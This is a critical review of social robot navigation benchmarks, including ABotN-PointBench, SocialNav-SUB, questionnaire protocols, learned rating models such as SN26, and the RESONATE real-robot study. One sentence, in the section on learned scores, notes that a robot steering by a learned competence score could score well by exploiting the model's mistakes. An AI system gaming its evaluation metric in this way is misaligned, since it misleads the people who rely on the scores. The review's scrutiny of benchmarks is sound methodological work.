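ABotN-PointBench has no separate measure of rule-breaking. An outdoor episode succeeds if the robot arrives with fewer than three "collision events", and an indoor episode only if it arrives with none. Gong and colleagues argue that a robot that meets these limits must have spent most of its journey on permitted ground.

That is true only if driving onto forbidden ground counts as a collision. It probably does, because they allow extra collisions outdoors to make up for small errors in the map's boundaries. But they don't define a collision event. If one unbroken stretch on forbidden ground is a single event, a robot could drive 30 m down a vehicle lane and still succeed.

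An earlier benchmark from the same group did measure violations separately. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, called it SocNav Bench, which is easy to confuse with SocNavBench, the test that replays recorded pedestrians. Its distance compliance rate (DCR) for an episode is:

DCR = distance travelled on permitted ground / total distance travelled

The DCR is zero if the robot fails the episode, so the average combines obeying the rules with reaching the goal. Dividing it by the success rate gives the average compliance in successful episodes, which is the last column here:

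| Model | Success rate | DCR | DCR ÷ success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 43.3% | 26.5% | 61% |
| ViNT | 45.6% | 31.4% | 69% |
| NoMaD | 41.1% | 29.5% | 72% |
| CityWalker | 47.8% | 36.1% | 76% |
| SocialNav | 86.1% | 82.5% | 96% |

In the episodes where GNM reached its goal, 39% of the distance it travelled was on forbidden ground, so reaching the goal doesn't guarantee compliance. Guo and colleagues report that SocialNav's compliance is more than double CityWalker's. Much of that difference comes from SocialNav reaching more goals, but SocialNav also kept to permitted ground better when both succeeded (96% against 76%).

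DCR still counts a metre travelled on a lawn the same as a metre travelled on a busy road. Reporting each kind of violation separately would distinguish robots that only cut across lawns from those that endanger traffic.

### The developers' own model comes first

Gong and colleagues tested seven models on ABotN-PointBench:

| Model | Outdoor success | Outdoor success, longest routes | Indoor success |
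|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 39.1% | 18.7% | 26.7% |
| CityWalker | 48.9% | 33.3% | 21.7% |
| NoMaD | 56.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| ViNT | 62.2% | 44.0% | 27.9% |
| SocialNav | 72.0% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| ABot-N0 | 76.9% | 65.3% | 89.6% |
| ABot-N1 | 92.9% | 88.0% | 95.4% |

ABot-N1's lead is far too large to be due to chance. However, its developers also designed the benchmark, and the two models ranked next in the outdoor tests, ABot-N0 and SocialNav, come from the same group at Amap, Alibaba's mapping business.

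ABot-N1 also trained on more than 800 other scans whose maps make the same distinction between permitted and forbidden ground. A later stage of training penalized it for choosing points too close to forbidden areas. The benchmark therefore tests almost exactly what ABot-N1 learned to do, whereas the four models from other groups had no such training. Gong and colleagues don't state whether they kept the 31 test scenes out of the training data, as Guo and colleagues did for SocNav Bench. An independent test in newly scanned places would show how much of ABot-N1's lead remains.

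The indoor results probably reveal little about social rules. Under the group's earlier annotation guidelines, all unobstructed indoor floor is permitted. If the new maps follow the same convention, the indoor episodes test only whether the robot can avoid walls and furniture.

### Questions about people and robots

*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests scene understanding without any driving. Its 60 scenes come from SCAND, a collection of recordings of people steering robots around a university campus. Each scene lasts 2.5 seconds and is shown as ten images, with a numbered circle on each relevant person and a view from above showing where everyone is.

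The benchmark has 4,968 multiple-choice questions of three kinds:

- **Spatial:** Is person 2 ahead of the robot, behind it, to its left or to its right? Is that person in the way of the goal?
- **Spatiotemporal:** Has the person moved closer to the robot? Does their path cross the robot's route?
- **Social:** Is the person affecting the robot's movement? Is the robot avoiding, overtaking, following, yielding to or not considering that person?

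The reference answers come from 153 participants in the United States, and at least five people answered for each scene. Since people often disagree, Munje and colleagues score a model by its probability of agreement (PA), the share of participants who chose the same answer as the model, averaged over all questions.

Suppose three of five participants answer that the robot is avoiding someone and two that it is yielding. A model that answers "yielding to" gets a PA of 0.4. Consensus-weighted agreement divides this by the share who chose the most popular answer, giving 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The same answer would score only 0.25 if the split were four to one, so the weighted measure penalizes a minority answer less when people disagree more.

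### A few simple rules beat the models

Munje and colleagues also wrote a simple program that answers questions using people's estimated positions. If a person's path crosses the line from the robot to its goal, the program answers that the person is in the way and that the robot is avoiding them.

| Source of answers | PA, all questions | PA, social questions | Consensus-weighted, all |
|---|---|---|---|
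| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Simple rules | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Average participant | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The highest possible PA score is 0.74, because the most popular answers match only 74% of individual responses. The best model, o4-mini, agreed with participants slightly more often than they agreed with one another, but the simple rules scored higher.

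Munje and colleagues conclude that the models are not ready for this task. The result also casts doubt on the questions, because the winning program has no rule for recognising that a robot is yielding. It can do well without one because most people in a crowd have no effect on the robot. When asked how the robot was responding to a person, o4-mini answered "not considering" 84% of the time, and at least one participant agreed in 97% of those cases. It answered "yielding to" only 3% of the time, and no participant agreed in 57% of those cases. The average score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model understands the encounters that matter most for social navigation, and scoring each type of response separately would help.

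Some of the social mistakes came from spatial mistakes. When Munje and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 the participants' most common answers to the spatial and spatiotemporal questions, its PA on whether a person was affecting the robot rose from 0.64 to 0.78, and its scores on the other six social questions rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are much more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The questions would still have the same weakness even if a newer model scored higher than the rules.

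### Describing a scene and moving through it

SocialNav-SUB records only a robot's answers about a scene and ABotN-PointBench records only its movement, so neither shows whether good descriptions lead to good movement. A robot could correctly report that a woman is waiting for it to pass and then drive into her, and SocialNav-SUB would still record a correct answer.

Munje and colleagues tested this by marking several possible next positions on an image and asking a model to choose one. They counted a choice as correct if it matched where the human operator had actually driven. Some prompts also included a description of the scene, from one of three sources:

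| Model | No description | Random description | Model's own | Participants' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 36.1% | 30.9% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 37.2% | 34.7% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 37.2% | 42.1% |

The participants' descriptions helped all three models by 8 to 10 percentage points. But those descriptions were partly advice, because they said what the robot *should* do about each person, such as avoid or follow them. Even with that advice, the models matched the operator's choice less than half the time, although some of their other choices may have been equally polite.

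The test offers little support for using SocialNav-SUB scores to predict which model will choose better positions. Gemini 2.0 chose positions at least as well as o4-mini, despite scoring lower on the questions. But the test covered only three models and about 60 scenes, so a larger one could easily show the reverse.

*SocialNav*, in which the robot had to drive, provides better evidence. Guo and colleagues added three kinds of training data meant to teach understanding: images with permitted ground marked, written explanations of navigation decisions, and general questions about pictures. The success rate rose only from 82.2% to 84.4%, but DCR rose from 69.8% to 78.2%. In successful episodes, compliance rose from about 85% to 93%. Learning about scenes evidently helped the robot obey the rules, but all three kinds of data were added together, and the marked images may account for most of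 the gain because they teach the same distinction that DCR measures.

Fluent explanations are a less reliable sign that a model will choose the right action. When Ahmadi and colleagues were choosing training data for HUMA's vision-language model, one dataset raised the similarity score between the model's written answers and the reference answers from 0.51 to 0.69, but lowered its accuracy at choosing an action from 82.5% to 76.2%. These percentages fit a test of 80 questions, so the drop may be only five answers and could be due to chance. Another dataset improved both measures, so the two abilities don't necessarily conflict.

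HUMA also had a recurring problem in the simulator. The model often responded correctly to the person in front of the robot, then filled the rest of its eight-move plan with "forward". Asking the model about the current scene would not reveal this problem.

SocialNav-SUB also does not measure how long an answer takes. In *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) report that vision-language models can take from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds to respond, while a robot moving among people needs to update its controls about ten times a second. A person walking at 1.2 m/s covers 2.4 m in two seconds, so a correct description may be out of date when it arrives. They recommend that a separate planner handle fast control while the language model supplies goals and constraints.

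### Whose rules?

Both benchmarks turn particular people's expectations into a standard. Guo and colleagues' guidelines define permitted ground as places where both the law and common social norms allow pedestrians to walk. They rule out ornamental lawns and cycle lanes everywhere, although some parks welcome people on the grass and some streets have no pavement. The guidelines also apply pedestrian rules to robots. If a city instead required delivery robots to use the cycle lane, a robot that obeyed would fail the test.

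Annotators may also disagree about what is reasonable. *E-SocialNav* (2026) describes a scene where its model recommended stopping, while the reference answer was to turn left slowly. Either might be acceptable. The paper attributes this disagreement to a cautious bias in human annotation. It also reports limited social compliance for Claude and GPT-4o, judged by how closely their answers match such annotations, and calls for a larger benchmark covering different cultures and situations.

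Collecting answers from more countries would not be enough if the benchmark then pooled them. Suppose ten participants say which side of a corridor a robot should keep to, five from a place where people keep left and five from a place where they keep right. Each answer has a PA of 0.5 and a consensus-weighted score of 0.5/0.5 = 1.0. A robot that always kept left would get full marks despite being wrong in one of the two places, because the pooled score can't distinguish conflicting local rules from differences in personal taste.

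A better approach would be to score each place separately and tell the robot which rules apply there. For outdoor maps, annotators could record only the type of surface, with a separate list of local rules specifying what is permitted. Researchers could then run the same route twice, once with cycle lanes forbidden and once with them required, and check whether the robot changes its path. A robot that had memorised one city's rules would fail one of the two runs.

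## A questionnaire protocol: asking people after staged encounters

The woman could report, in half a minute, most of what the formulas miss about the corridor encounter. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (Pirk, Lee and colleagues, 2022) builds a benchmark on this idea. A participant and a real robot act out a standard encounter, and the participant immediately rates four or five statements about it.

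### Five encounters and 21 statements

Pirk and colleagues staged each encounter in two places in the same building:

- **Frontal approach:** the two approach each other in a straight line, and the robot should yield early.
- **Intersection wait:** their paths cross, the participant keeps walking, and the robot should stop until the participant is out of sight.
- **Intersection gesture:** both stop, the participant waves the robot on, and it should go.
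- **Narrow doorway:** whoever reaches the door first goes through first.
- **Blind corner:** they meet unexpectedly, and the robot should yield or have avoided the meeting.

Participants receive brief instructions. For the frontal approach, they learn which line to walk, when to start, and that the robot should yield. Other laboratories can easily repeat these instructions, but participants then know what to look for and may mark a robot down for something they would otherwise have ignored.

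Ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 0 for "cannot tell" or a run that went wrong. For complaints, a rating r becomes 6 − r, so that higher is always better. The score is the average. Here are invented answers for the two versions of the corridor encounter:

| Statement | Robot that drove on | Robot that made room |
|---|---|---|
| It moved to avoid me | 1 | 5 |
| It obstructed my path (reversed) | 5 → 1 | 1 → 5 |
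| It kept a safe and comfortable distance | 2 | 4 |
| It nearly collided with me (reversed) | 4 → 2 | 1 → 5 |
| It was clear what it wanted to do | 4 | 4 |
| Score | 2.0 | 4.6 |

The eight standard measures either tied these two robots or favoured the wrong one.

Pirk and colleagues found a gap almost as wide between two real policies. One was a model predictive controller. The other used the same controller but followed waypoints from a neural network trained on 300 expert runs of the frontal approach. Over 20 runs each, the controller alone scored 2.2 and the version with the network scored 4.3. Pirk and colleagues don't report how many people took part in this comparison or whether the participants knew which policy was running.

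The best argument for asking the person involved is a blind-corner run in which the robot drove onto the participant's foot. An observer would hardly have noticed, but the participant strongly agreed on the questionnaire that the robot had nearly collided with them head-on.

### Do the scores repeat?

Pirk and colleagues tested repeatability by running the plain controller ten times per encounter in each place. Some of their printed scores don't match the averages they give for the individual statements, so the table also shows recalculated scores.

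| Encounter | First place, printed | First place, recalculated | Second place, printed | Second place, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal approach | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Intersection wait | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Intersection gesture | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Narrow doorway | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Blind corner | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The 1.3 is probably a copying error, since the standard deviation printed below it is also 1.3. The doorway scores are too low because the paper reverse-scores "It was clear what the robot wanted to do" as if it were a complaint, so participants' strong agreement with the statement lowered the robot's scores.

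With these corrections, scores from the two places differ by at most half a point, which supports the claim that the protocol works in different buildings. Scores for individual statements vary much more. In the gesture encounter, agreement that the robot slowed down and stopped averaged 3.8 in one place and 1.8 in the other.

The same thing happened when one participant did the frontal approach 90 times, in three sets. The printed scores are 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6, and Pirk and colleagues conclude that batches of up to 30 runs are enough. But the average rating for "The robot nearly collided with me" went from 2.0 to 1.0 to 3.0. The robot may have come closer in some sets, in which case the participant was right to change the rating. Without a record of the distances, nobody can tell whether the ratings were unreliable or the robot behaved inconsistently.

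### Carrying cartons past a robot

In *Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation* (2022), Okunevich, Hilaire and colleagues gave participants a job instead of asking them to act out an encounter. Twenty volunteers carried three cartons across a 2.5 by 4 m room while a robot drove back and forth along or across their path at up to 0.3 m/s. They reasoned that busy people would pay less attention to the robot, as they would in a warehouse.

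The robot used four open-source methods in turn. Move_base, a standard navigation program, has no social component. Social Navigation Layers (SNL) adds a zone around each person that the robot avoids when it can, and Time Dependent Planning (TDP) adds zones where the person is about to be. CADRL is a collision-avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning.

After each method, participants used the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) to rate, from 1 to 9, how well each of 18 words described the robot. Six words measure warmth (such as "compassionate"), six competence ("reliable") and six discomfort ("scary"). The table shows the averages rescaled from 0 to 1. The last column divides the robot's time without a participant by its time with one, so 1.00 means the robot lost no time.

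| Method | Warmth | Competence | Discomfort | Runs without hitting anyone | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDP | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 85% | 0.74 |
| SNL | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 92% | 0.77 |
| Move_base | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 80% | 0.83 |
| CADRL | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 100% | 1.00 |

CADRL never hit anyone and lost no time, so it would have ranked first by success rate or speed, yet participants liked it least. Okunevich and colleagues attribute this to the open-source version of the software, which made the robot alternate between freezing and moving aggressively. TDP was the slowest because it often waited for the participant to move aside.

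CADRL's last place looks secure, but the order of the other three methods is uncertain. Their scores are close, and the paper's statistical test shows only that some of the methods differ, not which ones.

Okunevich and colleagues also recommend the time ratio, along with a similar ratio for distance, as a substitute when researchers can't ask people. The evidence for this is weak. The time ratio ranks the four methods in exactly the reverse order of their competence ratings, but a measure unrelated to the ratings would match that order or its reverse one time in twelve, and they tried six measures. Across individual results, neither ratio had a correlation stronger than 0.2 with any of the three ratings. A measure of closeness did much better, with a correlation of −0.70 with warmth. It divides the time the robot spent within 0.2 m of the participant by the time it spent within 0.4 m.

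### What makes a questionnaire trustworthy

A good questionnaire gives stable answers when the same person has the same experience twice, and its questions measure what they claim to measure. Pirk and colleagues' protocol has a problem with the second requirement. One statement for the intersection wait is "The robot changed course to let me pass", but the ideal robot in that encounter stops without changing course. A participant who rated that statement 1 and the other three 5 would give perfect behaviour a score of only 4.0.

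Researchers often check whether questions belong together with Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ²)

Here k is the number of questions, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to question i, and σ² is the variance of the total. Alpha approaches 1 when people who give high answers to one question also give high answers to the others. Okunevich and colleagues got alphas between 0.92 and 0.94 for the three parts of RoSAS. This shows that answers to the words in each part are closely correlated, but not that "happy" or "organic" is a useful thing to ask about a robot that has just driven past.

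Standard wording makes studies comparable, but Repiso, Garrell and Sanfeliu, in *Real-Life Experiment Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Collaborative Navigation Tasks*, found that people without robotics experience lose sight of the task they have just done when the questions are generic. A sensible compromise is to ask a short set of standard questions and a few specific ones about the encounter.

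The order of the tests matters too, since a robot that behaves rudely can affect how people see the next one. Okunevich and colleagues used a Latin square, a schedule in which each method comes first, second and so on equally often. Francis and colleagues say that answers become less reliable as a questionnaire gets longer, and that people are less willing to take part if surveys come too often. They suggest answer scales that fit the question, such as "unsafe" to "safe", with a "not applicable" option.

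People also adjust their expectations after first meeting a robot, which can immediately make later encounters smoother, and they may behave differently again by the hundredth. The participant who did 90 frontal approaches was therefore a poor stand-in for a hospital visitor meeting a robot for the first time. A robot that staff will pass every day needs ratings from both early and late encounters.

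Many studies recruit students, often from technical subjects, who may have seen robots in class or around campus. All of Okunevich and colleagues' volunteers came from one technical university. A few people with strong views can also skew the results of a small sample. In *PARSNiP* (Zhou, Vroon and colleagues, 2025), three of 30 participants were uneasy around the robot even when it stood still, and one was happy with whatever it did. Pirk and colleagues used only three people to check agreement between participants, so one person like that would have supplied a third of the ratings.

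### Scores learned from ratings

In 2023, Francis and colleagues objected to learned measures because none scored a whole task. Several of the same researchers have since built one that does, called SN26. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) showed people overhead videos of robots driving to a goal, each with a description of the robot's job. The raters used a slider that ran from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good"). Only 182 of the 4,427 original recordings came from real robots.

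SN26 is a neural network that processes each recording step by step, including the robot's speed, its distance from people and any collisions. A language model turns the description of the job into ten numbers for things like urgency and risk. On 211 test recordings, SN26's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ratings. The best single hand-crafted measure, the largest number of people within 0.4 m of the robot, had a correlation of −0.42.

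That comparison favors SN26, which combines many measures, including collisions and distances. A simple weighted sum of the same measures would have been a fairer baseline. On the 0-to-1 scale, the average error was 0.16 for individual ratings but 0.05 against the average rating of a set of control videos that many people had scored. Part of the larger error is therefore probably due to disagreement between raters, which no model could predict.

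SN26 was also trained on ratings from a rather uniform group. Of 49 raters, 15 didn't finish the control questions, and Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues removed another 12 for contradicting themselves or departing too far from the average. This removes careless answers, but may also exclude people with sincere but unusual preferences. They then split the data by recording, so the test ratings come from the same 22 people as the training ratings and don't show how well SN26 would predict a new person's ratings.

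In demonstrations, the job descriptions affect the scores as intended. A robot fetching a fire extinguisher scores close to zero at the slowest speed, and one carrying a deadly virus is penalized more for going fast. But in the main test, removing any one group of these context numbers barely affected accuracy.

Another concern is that the raters were onlookers. *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well onlookers can judge what the person involved thought. Sixty participants in virtual reality followed a robot through a warehouse. The robot sometimes spun on the spot or went the wrong way, and the simulation paused so that participants could rate the robot's competence from 1 to 5. Other people then watched replays that included the participant's facial expressions and guessed the rating. They were right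 42% of the time, and the best predictive model was right 52% of the time. Both did better when they only had to tell low ratings from the rest.

The same data provide the best test of predicting new people's ratings. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 59 participants and tested it on the sixtieth, repeating this until each participant had been left out once. It predicted whether a participant would rate the robot's competence as high (4 or 5) or low with 84% accuracy, compared with 81% for the earlier model. For the clarity of the robot's intentions, the accuracies were 79% and 76%.

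The model predicts well for unseen people, but its predictions have little to do with manners. It predicts competence only from how the robot turns and whether it gets closer to its goal. Diehl and colleagues left out walls and other pedestrians to keep the model simple. It works because the bad behaviour in the data was mostly spinning and going the wrong way. The model would probably predict a high rating for the corridor robot, which drove straight to its door.

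Predicting appropriateness with a real robot has proved harder. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, participants walked along a marked path 1.2 m wide while a hidden operator made the robot block, squeeze or swerve towards them. They later watched two-second clips of themselves and rated how appropriately the robot had behaved. A model using only movement sorted the clips into two groups with 63% accuracy, while always guessing the larger group could have achieved up to 60%. Adding the participants' own reports of their emotions and attention raised accuracy to 79%, but a robot that can ask people for those reports could instead ask them directly whether its behaviour was appropriate.

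### Ratings as evidence

Ratings are subjective but not random. *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) showed 70 people in three countries animations of a real robot in eight kinds of encounter, with three controller settings in each. The ratings differed between settings in all eight. This is better evidence that people agree than the ratings from Pirk and colleagues' three participants, although the 70 raters were never in a room with the robot.

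The time needed depends on what researchers want to measure. In Pirk and colleagues' protocol, an encounter takes 15 to 45 seconds and answering the questions takes another 20 to 40. Twenty participants could each meet two robots once in each of the ten settings, for 400 encounters, in about four to nine and a half hours, not counting recruitment and resetting the robot. This would be far more informative than 400 encounters with one person because it would show how much people differ. Collecting the virtual-reality ratings took months because training a model requires thousands of examples.

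Learned scores are most useful between such studies, for picking out bad runs or comparing early versions of a robot. They become less useful as a test once a robot uses them to decide how to move, as in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026), which adapts a real robot's navigation to predicted competence. A robot could then score well by exploiting the model's mistakes, and only new ratings from people would reveal this.

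## RESONATE: 320 runs of a real robot among people

Pirk and colleagues had their participants' ratings but no record of how close the robot came. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues collected both ratings and distances for *RESONATE*, a benchmark from November 2026. They drove a real robot among people 320 times, tracked everyone's position to within millimetres, and asked the participants to rate the robot. Their results can help test the assumption behind most earlier benchmarks that people are more comfortable when a robot keeps further away.

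### The robot, the room and the encounters

The robot was a Jackal, a small four-wheeled machine weighing about 17 kg. It drove at up to 0.6 m/s, roughly half walking pace, in a 4 by 5 m area. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the robot and on a frame that each participant wore around the neck.

Trepella and colleagues compared eight controllers. Six were versions of DWA and MPPI, the two planners that treat people like any other obstacle. Each planner ran in its plain form, with a raised-cost zone around people, and with a cost based on social forces. The other two controllers were ORCA and the social force model (SFM), which steered the robot directly. Each controller made five runs in each of eight scenarios, and the rest of the navigation software stayed the same.

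| Scenario | People | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | 1 | A person walks towards the robot in a hallway, keeping to the right |
| Overtaking | 1 | The robot starts behind a person walking the same way |
| Crossing 1 | 2 | Two people cross the robot's path from the same side, one after the other |
| Crossing 2 | 2 | Two people cross from opposite sides |
| Crossing 3 | 3 | Three people cross in an X, two of them side by side |
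| Narrow turn | 2 | The robot turns into a passage as a person comes out, then heads for a goal near someone else who is walking about |
| Mixed | 3 | One person stands still, one crosses near the start and one passes near the goal |
| Curious person | 1 | A person keeps blocking the robot's path from about half a metre away |

In the first seven scenarios, participants walked at 0.4 to 1 m/s, treated the robot as they would another person, and changed course only to avoid a collision. They therefore did some of the collision avoidance, and the benchmark does not measure how much.

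### Two ways to make a planner account for people

The software draws the raised-cost zone on the robot's map as a circle around a standing person, with the highest cost at the centre. For a walking person, it stretches the circle into an ellipse that points in the direction of travel. The planner can still send the robot through the zone, but it favours routes that avoid it, especially the part in front of the person.

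The second method uses a quantity called social work. It adds up the strength of the social force model's repulsions, which grow at close range, along the robot's path:

SW = Wᵣ + Σᵢ Wₚ,ᵢ

Wᵣ is the total strength of the forces on the robot from people and obstacles. Wₚ,ᵢ is the total strength of the robot's force on person i. These forces exist only in the model, as estimates of how strongly the robot and each person would tend to move away.

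Martini, Ostuni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Social Force Window Planner with Reinforcement Learning*, add this quantity to the cost by which DWA compares possible movements:

J = wₛCₛ + wₒCₒ + wᵥCᵥ + w_dC_d + wₕCₕ

Cₛ is the predicted social work. The other terms penalize being near obstacles, driving slowly, ending up far from the next point on the route, and facing the wrong way. The weights w determine how much each term matters. Setting wₛ to zero gives plain DWA.

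*Robot social navigation* (Trepella, 2024), a master's thesis from the same laboratory, added social work to MPPI as well. The software generates 750 random three-second movements, predicts how nearby people would react to each, and adds the resulting social work to that movement's score. It ignores anyone more than 3.5 m away or outside a 90° field of view. The DWA version had no field-of-view filter, and Trepella suggests adding one so that the planner would reject fewer movements. The rest of this section calls the two social-force versions SFM-DWA and SFM-MPPI.

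Trepella and colleagues also score the robots by social work divided by the duration of the run. A lower score is better, but, as with PSC, a robot can improve its score by getting stuck in open space. If the forces in an encounter add up to 12, the score is 1.5 for an 8-second run and 0.2 for a 60-second run.

The social work measure also favours the two controllers that minimise it. In the four easier scenarios, the version of each planner with the social-force cost had the lowest social work of the planner's three versions in seven of eight cases, but the largest average distance from people in only five. The lower social work mainly confirms that the planners reduced the cost they were designed to minimise.

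### Four ratings with a history

After each experiment, participants rated the robot from 1 to 5 on four qualities, without knowing which controller it had used. The overall rating averages the four. For the curious person, it leaves out safety because that person was deliberately getting in the way.

The ratings for the six DWA and MPPI controllers are almost identical to those in Trepella's thesis, which covered 240 runs from July to September 2024. These are probably the same runs, with 80 runs of ORCA and SFM added later. This matters because the thesis describes the questions differently:

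| Rating | Definition in RESONATE | Description in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoids collisions, near-collisions and intrusions into personal space | "Unobtrusiveness", explained to participants as how much the robot hindered them |
| Friendliness | Follows social norms, such as keeping right and not cutting in front of people | Overall friendliness |
| Naturalness | Moves smoothly | "Smoothness", with sudden stops counting against the robot |
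| Foresight | Anticipates where people will go and responds to sudden changes | Reacts to obstacles and changes course |

If the ratings do come from the earlier runs, most of the "safety" scores are responses to a question about being hindered. A person can feel safe beside a robot that is in the way, so the "safety" label overstates what the question measured.

### The most reliable robot and the best-liked robot

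The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 of the 320 runs (87%). In 24 of the 42 failures, it had not arrived after 60 seconds and the run timed out. It hit a person in 7 runs and the surroundings in 8, and failed because of a navigation software fault in the other 3.

DWA with the raised-cost zone was the most reliable controller, succeeding in all 40 runs. Its true failure rate could still be several percent, since a robot that fails 7% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 40 times in a row. Plain DWA succeeded in 39 runs.

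Participants rated SFM-MPPI highest overall, with an average of 3.5 across the eight scenarios. That is only half a point above the middle of the scale, but the other seven controllers averaged between 2.8 and 3.1. SFM-MPPI also had the highest rating in four scenarios. Trepella and colleagues consider it the best balance of reliability, efficiency and social acceptance, and the thesis gives its success rate as 93%.

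ORCA and SFM did less well as robot controllers than their popularity for simulating crowds might suggest. ORCA often wavered: in Crossing 2, its changes of direction added up to 41 radians, or more than six full turns, on a path of about 7 m, compared with 1.7 radians, or about a quarter of a turn, for plain DWA. Differences in how much the controllers changed direction are the best supported in the benchmark, and were statistically significant in seven of the eight scenarios.

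The results on the real robot also differed from those in simulation. While tuning the six DWA and MPPI controllers in a simulated building, Trepella found that the MPPI versions almost always got through and the DWA versions struggled in narrow places. In the laboratory, the thesis reports success rates of 98% for plain DWA and 80% for plain MPPI. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the simulated layout was different and the tuning runs were informal. SFM-DWA tended to get stuck in tight spaces both in simulation and in the laboratory.

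### The narrow turn

That weakness was most obvious in the narrow turn, the hardest scenario, where the eight controllers succeeded in only 67.5% of runs. The distances in the table are averages over the whole run, measured from the robot's edge to the nearest person's edge.

| Controller | Average distance | Success rate | Safety | Naturalness | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM-DWA | 0.83 m | 20% | 3.62 | 1.00 | 2.38 |
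| ORCA | 0.60 m | 20% | 3.38 | 1.75 | 2.44 |
| SFM-MPPI | 0.52 m | 100% | 3.70 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
| Plain MPPI | 0.50 m | 60% | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.85 |
| DWA with zone | 0.50 m | 100% | 3.20 | 2.40 | 3.05 |
| MPPI with zone | 0.47 m | 60% | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| SFM | 0.45 m | 80% | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| Plain DWA | 0.36 m | 100% | 2.60 | 3.10 | 2.70 |

SFM-DWA kept the largest distance and had the lowest overall rating. In its four failed runs, it stopped halfway round the corner just as the person appeared. In the fifth, it reached the goal after 55 seconds, while plain MPPI's successful runs took 15 seconds on average. Every participant who rated SFM-DWA gave it the lowest possible score for naturalness, so its average was 1.00.

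A benchmark that ranked these robots by distance would put SFM-DWA first and ORCA second, although participants liked those two least. Ranking by success rate would not match their preferences either. Plain DWA always reached the goal but had a low rating, while plain MPPI had the highest rating despite failing twice in five runs.

The large distance may be a result of failure. A robot stuck at the corner never gets near the second person, who is walking around close to the goal, and the time it spends stuck counts towards its average distance. The overtaking scenario probably shows this effect. The thesis leaves out timeouts and gives SFM-MPPI an average distance of 0.48 m there, while *RESONATE* includes every run and gives 0.93 m. If both used the same five runs, the robot must have averaged about 2.7 m in the one that failed, probably because it stopped while the person walked on.

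The only statistically reliable difference in ratings also involves SFM-DWA and MPPI. In the narrow turn, people rated SFM-DWA as less natural than plain MPPI and SFM-MPPI. Trepella and colleagues ran 39 tests on the ratings, and about two would have looked significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence from each test. The gap in overall ratings, 2.38 against 3.85, was not significant after this correction, and neither were the differences in distance.

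### Distance and ratings in the other scenarios

The correlations below repeat this check for every scenario. They are calculated from the paper's published averages and do not appear in the paper itself. Each one compares the ranking of the eight controllers by distance with their ranking by rating. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

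| Scenario | Controller that kept furthest away | Its place by overall rating | Distance and overall rating | Distance and safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | SFM-MPPI | 1st | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Overtaking | SFM-MPPI | 7th | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Crossing 1 | SFM-DWA | 3rd | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Crossing 2 | MPPI with zone | 8th | −0.51 | −0.42 |
| Crossing 3 | DWA with zone | 3rd | 0.21 | 0.57 |
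| Narrow turn | SFM-DWA | 8th | −0.34 | 0.52 |
| Mixed | SFM | 8th | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Curious person | SFM | 7th | 0.17 | – |

The controller that kept furthest from people had the best overall rating in one scenario and the worst in three. The correlations between average distance and overall rating have a mean of about 0.1, so measuring distance is a poor substitute for asking people to rate the robot.

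Distance is a better guide to the safety rating, with an average correlation of about 0.4. Trepella and colleagues report a strong correlation in Passing and Crossing 1, but it is weaker in all the other scenarios. With only eight controllers, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of those weaker correlations does.

SFM-DWA had the highest average safety rating of the eight controllers, 3.5, but its naturalness rating was 1.5 or lower in four scenarios. Participants apparently recognised that it was staying out of their way but still disliked how it moved.

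Distance probably affects ratings most when a robot comes very close. In four of the 64 combinations of controller and scenario, the average distance was below 0.3 m, and the overall rating averaged 2.4. It averaged 3.1 for distances from 0.3 to 1 m and 3.0 for larger distances. Three of the four closest cases come from the mixed scenario, so something else about that scenario may have lowered the ratings.

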